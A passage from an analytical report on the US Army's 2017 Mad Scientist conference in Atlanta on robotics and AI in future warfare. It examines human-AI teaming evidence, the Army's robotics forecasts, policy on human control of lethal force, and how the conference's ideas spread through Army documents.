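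The Army's comparison fails if AI alone regularly does better than a commander with the same AI. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining them tended to help when people were better than the AI and hurt when the AI was better. Combinations also did worse at making decisions than at creating content, which counts against a claim about commanders.

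A person could make a good system worse. Suppose an AI gets 90 decisions out of 100 right, and its commander overrules it 12 times. If the commander corrects 4 mistakes but overturns 8 correct decisions, the team gets 86 right. The commander helps only if they can tell when the AI is wrong, and a long run of correct decisions gives them fewer chances to practise.

Goh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, found something similar when they gave 50 doctors written medical cases. Doctors who could use GPT-4 had a median score of 76 per cent, against 74 per cent for those with only their usual references. Access to GPT-4 helped the doctors very little, even though GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

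Nobody was trying to deceive the doctors, and their cases had known answers, so these results may not carry over to battle. A commander may also know things that no database contains, such as that a battalion is exhausted. But the AI systems in these experiments are now old, and people have probably become less useful in tasks where AI was already ahead.

In "mission command", senior leaders set the aim and local units decide how to achieve it. The RAND team expects this practice to survive because forward units and headquarters each know things the other does not. This is a good argument for making some decisions locally, but it doesn't show that a human has to make them.

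The Army's 2018 summary suggests a partnership between people and machines, but it also reports a forecast that fits awkwardly with that conclusion. Another 2017 conference, which the Mad Scientist team held with NASA's Langley Research Center, concluded that the "fight after next" would set AI against AI. A commander who had to approve every step would slow down one side of that fight. A person could instead set the aims and limits and leave the rest to the software, but that would be a much more limited partnership than the one the summary suggests.

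Of the three conclusions, this one has held up worst as a claim about performance. A better reason to keep commanders in the team is that somebody has to be accountable for the killing, which would be true even if the AI made better decisions alone.

### The robotics strategy and its forecasts

The Robotic and Autonomous Systems Strategy, which TRADOC released on the conference's second day, was more specific. According to C4ISRNET's *Robots are here to stay in the Army, says report* (2017), its goals were to unify the Army's robotics efforts, guide its spending and identify technologies that were nearly ready. *Robotic and Autonomous Systems Strategy* (Dvorak, 2017), a set of Army slides from two weeks later, lists five objectives for robots over the next 25 years: help soldiers know what is around them, lighten their physical and mental workloads, improve supply, make movement easier and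 protect the force.

The plan had three stages, which IDGA's *The U.S. Army Robotic and Autonomous Systems Strategy in the Near, Mid* lists as "realistic" objectives for 2017 to 2020, "feasible" ones for 2021 to 2030 and "visionary" ones for 2031 to 2040. Over that time, soldiers would go from constantly watching their robots to working with them as a hunter works with a bird dog, a comparison from DSIAC's *U.S. Army Unveils Robotics, Autonomous Systems Strategy* (2016).

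This was a plan as well as a forecast. An army can make a prediction about its own equipment come true by paying for the equipment, so a wrong prediction may reflect its budget as much as its understanding of technology. According to the TRADOC draft, even the near-term objectives were only partially funded.

Kimmons reported that the Army expected troops to patrol cities by 2025 with a robot, the Squad Multipurpose Equipment Transport, carrying their rucksacks. This forecast came partly true. In 2019 the Army chose an eight-wheeled vehicle from General Dynamics that could carry about 1,000 pounds, and ordered 624 of them. An infantry brigade has 81 rifle squads, so at one vehicle per squad the order would equip fewer than eight brigades. Soldiers usually steered the vehicle from a handset, so it was more remote-controlled than autonomous. In 2024 the Army hired two companies to build prototypes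 of a successor.

The "warrior suit", an exoskeleton with computers that would give the wearer intelligence updates and links to weapons, has held up much worse. US Special Operations Command abandoned the full combat version of its own armoured suit, known as TALOS, in 2019. Army researchers then tested lighter devices that support a soldier's back when lifting, but by 2025 no American infantry unit had gone into combat in powered suits. Scharre was right to be doubtful in 2017, when he noted that the Army had no active programme to produce exoskeletons in the 2020s.

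Self-driving convoys were a more modest idea, since the driverless trucks only had to follow a lead truck. The Army fitted heavy supply trucks with the equipment and let soldiers try them, then turned to adapting commercial self-driving technology. By 2025, driverless convoys were still not a normal way to move supplies.

Dvorak's slides also included a section on a "robotic wingman", an uncrewed vehicle that would fight beside crewed ones. The idea led to the Robotic Combat Vehicle. In 2023 the Army paid four companies for prototypes of a light version, and in 2025 it halted the programme before production, during a wider overhaul of what it buys. By then the war in Ukraine had shown how easily a cheap drone can destroy an expensive vehicle, with or without a crew. The RAND team's advice to accept losses and avoid overloading robots with costly features is consistent with this.

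The strategy correctly expected that in 2025 small drones would fly over patrols and warn them of nearby enemies. By then, this was routine for both sides in Ukraine. The U.S. Army's draft also described the problems well. It expected faster enemies who could strike from further away, enemies with robots of their own, and crowded cities that would stretch communications "to the breaking point". Jamming strained communications more than crowds of city users did, but the Army was right to plan for unreliable communications.

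The forecast that autonomous systems will be fully integrated into the force by 2040 can't be proved wrong before then. It would be easier to judge if the Army had said what share of units must have the systems and what the systems must do without a human operator.

### Human control of lethal force

Sadowski's promise in Atlanta that humans would remain in charge of any decision to kill went further than US policy does. The Pentagon rewrote Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in January 2023. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each shot.

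A weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself generally has to pass a review by senior officials before development and another before it enters service. The directive exempts some human-supervised defences, such as those that protect a base against a sudden mass attack. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review when there is an urgent military need. The policy allows for the two situations that worried Scharre, a fight too fast for people and a drone that has lost its radio link. The Pentagon can change the policy without a vote in Congress. A 2023 law required only that the department report any changes.

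In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but the affirmation did not cover drones or other conventional weapons.

Extending it to them would be hard, because the two countries would first have to agree on what counts as human control. An officer who tells a swarm to attack any vehicle in a valley for the next hour has made a decision, although nobody looks at the individual vehicles. Checking compliance would also be hard, because a drone that waits for a person's approval can look identical to one that doesn't, and a software update may be enough to remove the need for approval.

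## How the conclusions were spread and what they influenced

The ideas from the Atlanta conference reached the rest of the Army mostly through shorter or broader documents, each further removed from what the speakers had said. An officer who came across them in 2019 was probably reading an official pamphlet about future war in general and might never have heard of the conference.

### Recordings, slides and the technical report

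The livestream carried the talks in full. The written material came out quickly but left a lot out. The Georgia Tech Research Institute published a short news story on 15 March, a week after the event. On 16 March TRADOC's intelligence staff, G-2, posted the agenda, the speakers' biographies and several sets of slides on APAN, a website where the US military shares unclassified material with outsiders. It added the slides of Scharre, Kott, Ackerman and Sidki the next day, and what appear to be recordings of the talks between 21 and 28 March.

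Slides preserve a speaker's claims better than the reasons for them. Fountain's slides, for example, end with a series of questions, and a reader can't tell how he would have answered them. Sidki explained more of his thinking in an account of his talk that SRI published on its website. The technical report didn't come out until 5 June, almost three months after the conference.

Download counts give a rough idea of how widely the conference material spread. An April 2024 copy of the APAN page lists 2,434 downloads for Scharre's slides, 1,811 for the technical report and 558 for Ackerman's slides. Scharre published a widely read book on autonomous weapons in 2018, which may partly explain the higher count for his slides. US Army Mad Scientist still had a copy of the page online in October 2025, with newer figures for some of the files.

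| File | Downloads, April 2024 | Downloads, October 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical report | 1,811 | 2,445 | 634 |
| Kott, recording | 511 | 638 | 127 |
| Kott, slides | 252 | 356 | 104 |
| Pippin, recording | 409 | 445 | 36 |
| Scharre, recording | 499 | 533 | 34 |
| Sidki, recording | 334 | 360 | 26 |

The report averaged about 22 downloads a month up to April 2024 and about 35 a month after that, an odd increase for the proceedings of an old conference. Some of the later downloads may come from programs that copy websites automatically. That would fit the small, similar increases for Pippin, Scharre and Sidki, but it wouldn't easily explain the report's 634 extra downloads.

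The report has been downloaded 2,445 times, which is fairly good for this site. A paper posted in May 2025 on another of the site's pages, US Army Mad Scientist's *Articles of Interest*, has had at least 372 downloads. But the report's total is small compared with the US Army's roughly one million soldiers, including part-time soldiers, and nobody knows how many of the downloads led to someone reading it.

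### The July 2017 paper

Seven weeks after posting the report, G-2 released a much broader paper, *The Operational Environment and the Changing Character of Future Warfare*, at another Mad Scientist conference, held at Georgetown University in Washington. Small Wars Journal republished the paper on 28 July, which gave it readers outside the Army's own websites.

In its notice of the paper, TRADOC G-2 divided the years up to 2050 into two periods. In the "Era of Accelerated Human Progress", from 2017 to 2035, opponents use new technology and doctrine to challenge American forces in several domains at once. In the "Era of Contested Equality", from 2035 to 2050, breakthroughs combine to change how people fight. According to Army Times, Perkins and his staff concluded that complete American supremacy was over and expected China to overtake Russia militarily within two decades. The Atlanta conference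 had covered the years 2030 to 2050, so most of its subject matter belonged to the second period.

The paper's most radical forecast is that at the end of that period technology "may even challenge the very nature of warfare itself". Military writers usually distinguish the character of war, which is how people fight, from its nature, which is what all wars have in common, such as fear, chance and a political purpose. Machines feel no fear, so a war fought mostly by machines would lack something that every earlier war had, though it would still involve chance and a political purpose.

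Mathison Hall, a Marine officer who won the Georgetown conference's writing contest, told the audience that war might reach a "Human Horizon", beyond which machines do the fighting. He said this could happen in 30 to 40 years or sooner, and that the infantry would then shrink to special forces and the troops who deal with civilians.

The Atlanta conference's own contribution to the paper is hard to identify. TRADOC G-2 (2017) acknowledged "critical inputs" from the Mad Scientist Initiative as a whole, without singling out the conference. The paper lists robotics, autonomy and AI first among the initiative's subjects, ahead of cyber warfare, megacities, biology and others. But G-2 worked on the paper for five years, and the conference took place in the last five months of that work. The speakers can hardly have supplied the framework, though they may have sharpened a few passages or confirmed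 what the staff already believed.

### A blog and a one-sentence summary

In late 2017 the initiative started a blog, the Mad Scientist Laboratory. A description of it copied by LittleSis, an online database of powerful people and organisations, calls it "a marketplace of ideas". Its first twenty posts included one on trends in AI, one on trends in robotics and one looking back at the initiative's 2017 work. These posts covered the conference's subjects, but they are weak evidence of its influence, because by then many people who wrote about future war were writing about AI.

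The blog helped the US Army Mad Scientist team publish its conclusions faster. The team posted the main takeaways from a later conference within about a week, according to MilitarySpot, whereas the Atlanta report had taken three months. The team also used the blog to collect ideas. One exercise on AI drew submissions from about 115 participants in military units, government, technology companies and universities. The organisers wanted them to look beyond weapons that choose their own targets and consider how AI might speed up everything else an army does.

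On 30 January 2018 the U.S. Army published a summary of the 2017 conferences in STAND-TO!, its series of one-page online briefings. The summary described the Atlanta conference, which included thirteen hours of talks, in one sentence of about forty words. That sentence mentions smart, connected things, which resemble Kott's networked battlefield, and the pairing of people with AI, which is close to what Scharre favoured. It leaves out Ackerman's discussion of terrorists, manufacturing, Cole's fiction and Sidki's worry that soldiers would not trust robots they had never trained with.

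The biggest omission is the argument over who decides to fire. Ethics appears only in the Georgetown conference entry, which includes a warning that fast-moving technology will challenge the Army's "policies and ethics". The Atlanta entry presents humans and AI as the best team but leaves out Scharre's reasons for thinking that an army might drop the human.

Later contributors to the blog returned to the question. In 2021 the initiative summarized a series of online events on robotics and autonomy, and its next post was an interview about the law and policy of lethal autonomous weapons.

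### From discussion paper to official pamphlet

G-2 published the July 2017 paper with a disclaimer that the views were the authors' own and asked readers for feedback. One commenter on the US Army Mad Scientist page doubted that automation would cause lasting unemployment and pointed out that many countries have high unemployment without being centres of conflict. Another objected to the division into two eras. G-2 kept revising the paper, which had reached version five by 23 October 2018.

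A year later TRADOC made the paper official as Pamphlet 525-92, *The Operational Environment and the Changing Character of Warfare* (2019). Its summary presents the operational environment that Army forces "will encounter", with no disclaimer about the authors' own views. TRADOC dropped "Future" from the title but kept the two eras and their dates. A forecast offered for discussion in 2017 was now the Army's standard description. This probably gave it more influence than any other document connected with the Atlanta conference, though by then the conference was only one of its many sources, and a minor one.

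The next version, TRADOC's *The Operational Environment (2021-2030)*, covered a nearer period, ending in the year where the Atlanta conference's period of study began. Its sections cover subjects including America's main rivals, climate change and COVID-19, but none is specifically about robots or AI. In the foreword, General Paul Funk, then TRADOC's commander, recalled that the 2019 pamphlet had described a battlespace "dominated by new technologies". In December 2024 TRADOC reused that pamphlet's number, 525-92, for a study of large-scale combat from 2024 to 2034. Army Mad Scientist (2025) still referred readers to Pamphlet 525-92 at the end of a podcast interview on AI and autonomous weapons.

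The conference was held to look more than ten years ahead, which TRADOC mostly stopped doing in these later documents. The shorter horizon is understandable, because a pandemic and a major war in Europe gave the Army's analysts more urgent things to study than 2050, and a ten-year forecast is easier to check.

### Evidence of influence

The Army claimed in the STAND-TO! briefing that its 2017 conferences had "assisted in the development" of the Multi-Domain Battle concept and the robotics strategy. It also said they had informed research spending and the Army's priorities for new equipment.

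The dates contradict the Army's claim about the robotics strategy. TRADOC had circulated a draft in 2016, before any of the three conferences, and released the finished document on the second day in Atlanta, too late for even the first morning's speakers to change it. The conference served mainly as a place to announce the strategy. Although the Army claimed neither, earlier Mad Scientist events may have helped with it, and the 2017 speakers may have affected how the Army carried it out.

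Multi-Domain Battle is a more plausible case of influence. The Army had officially introduced the concept in October 2016, according to DefenceTalk's report from Atlanta, and was still refining it at the time of the conference. In December 2018 TRADOC published a successor called Multi-Domain Operations. The timing allows for some influence, but the successor described how the Army should fight in 2028, and the conference was about 2030 to 2050, which makes it a poor fit as a source.

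Perkins told reporters in July 2017 that five years of research would contribute to a new field manual later that year. The manual, published in October, dealt mostly with large-scale combat by the forces the Army already had, so ideas about the swarms of the 2040s were of little use in it.

The Army also announced six priorities for new equipment that October: long-range missiles and artillery, combat vehicles, helicopters, communications networks, air defence, and soldiers' own weapons and gear. The conference may have influenced these choices, but none of the six was robotics or AI as such. The Army did want the new combat vehicles to be able to operate without a crew.

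Independent uses of the July 2017 paper and its updates are easier to find than those of the conference. An article in Small Wars Journal started from G-2's update of the operational environment. G-2 had reasoned from broad trends to the kinds of competition that would shape future wars, while the article reasoned from a particular kind of fighting to its wider consequences. It predicted that the two methods would reach similar conclusions, but because it built on G-2's work, their agreement would not be independent support. Someone also posted the paper, as TRADOC G-2's *Operational Environment Changing Character and Future Warfare*, in an APAN group for an elective course, so at least one class probably read it.

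No public document clearly ties the Atlanta conference to a line in the Army's budget or a passage in its doctrine. The conference may still have had an effect, since an officer who hears a talk and later writes a better requirement for a robot seldom cites the talk. But the Army made its claims about the conference's influence without offering any way to test them.

### After TRADOC

In 2018 the Army moved much of TRADOC's work on future war to a new headquarters, Army Futures Command. The 2025 reorganisation merged the two commands into Transformation and Training Command, or T2COM, according to the signal corps magazine Army Communicator. On 12 February 2026 T2COM activated a subordinate headquarters, Futures and Concepts Command, to design and experiment with the future force, according to DVIDS (2026), the US military's media service.

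That headquarters is already due to change. Scanlon (2026) reported in *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* that a memo of 1 October 2026 directs the Army's vice chief of staff to establish a Futures and Autonomous Systems Command. Singsit (2026) wrote in *US Army to redesignate Futures Command as FASCOM* that it will replace Futures and Concepts Command and be responsible for bringing autonomous systems into every part of the Army's fighting. The Army's 2017 robotics strategy had aimed to unify its scattered robotics work, and the new command will put much of that work under one three-star general. The use of drones in Ukraine is a far likelier reason for the decision than anything said at the Atlanta conference.

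The Mad Scientist Initiative continued after the reorganisation and is now part of T2COM's intelligence staff. It seems to attract fewer contributions than before. The Georgetown conference received more than 150 papers in 2017, whereas Small Wars Journal (2026) reported that a 2026 contest on transforming the Army drew 29 entries, including haikus, comics and a strategy game. The comparison is rough because the two contests had different requirements.

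The blog is still active and had published 595 posts by October 2026. In *The Evolution of the Loop* (2026), which Kunal Chauhan posted on 8 October, James Giordano and Elise Annett argue that drones are best understood as parts of a larger thinking network, an idea very close to Kott's "The Network is the Robot". They also warn of "cognitive compression", in which the time between detecting a target and acting on it becomes so short that people can hardly intervene. They want commanders to direct people and machines as one system, with humans still setting the commander's intent and bearing moral responsibility.

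Scharre raised the same problem in 2017, and the Army still has to settle how specific a commander's advance orders must be.
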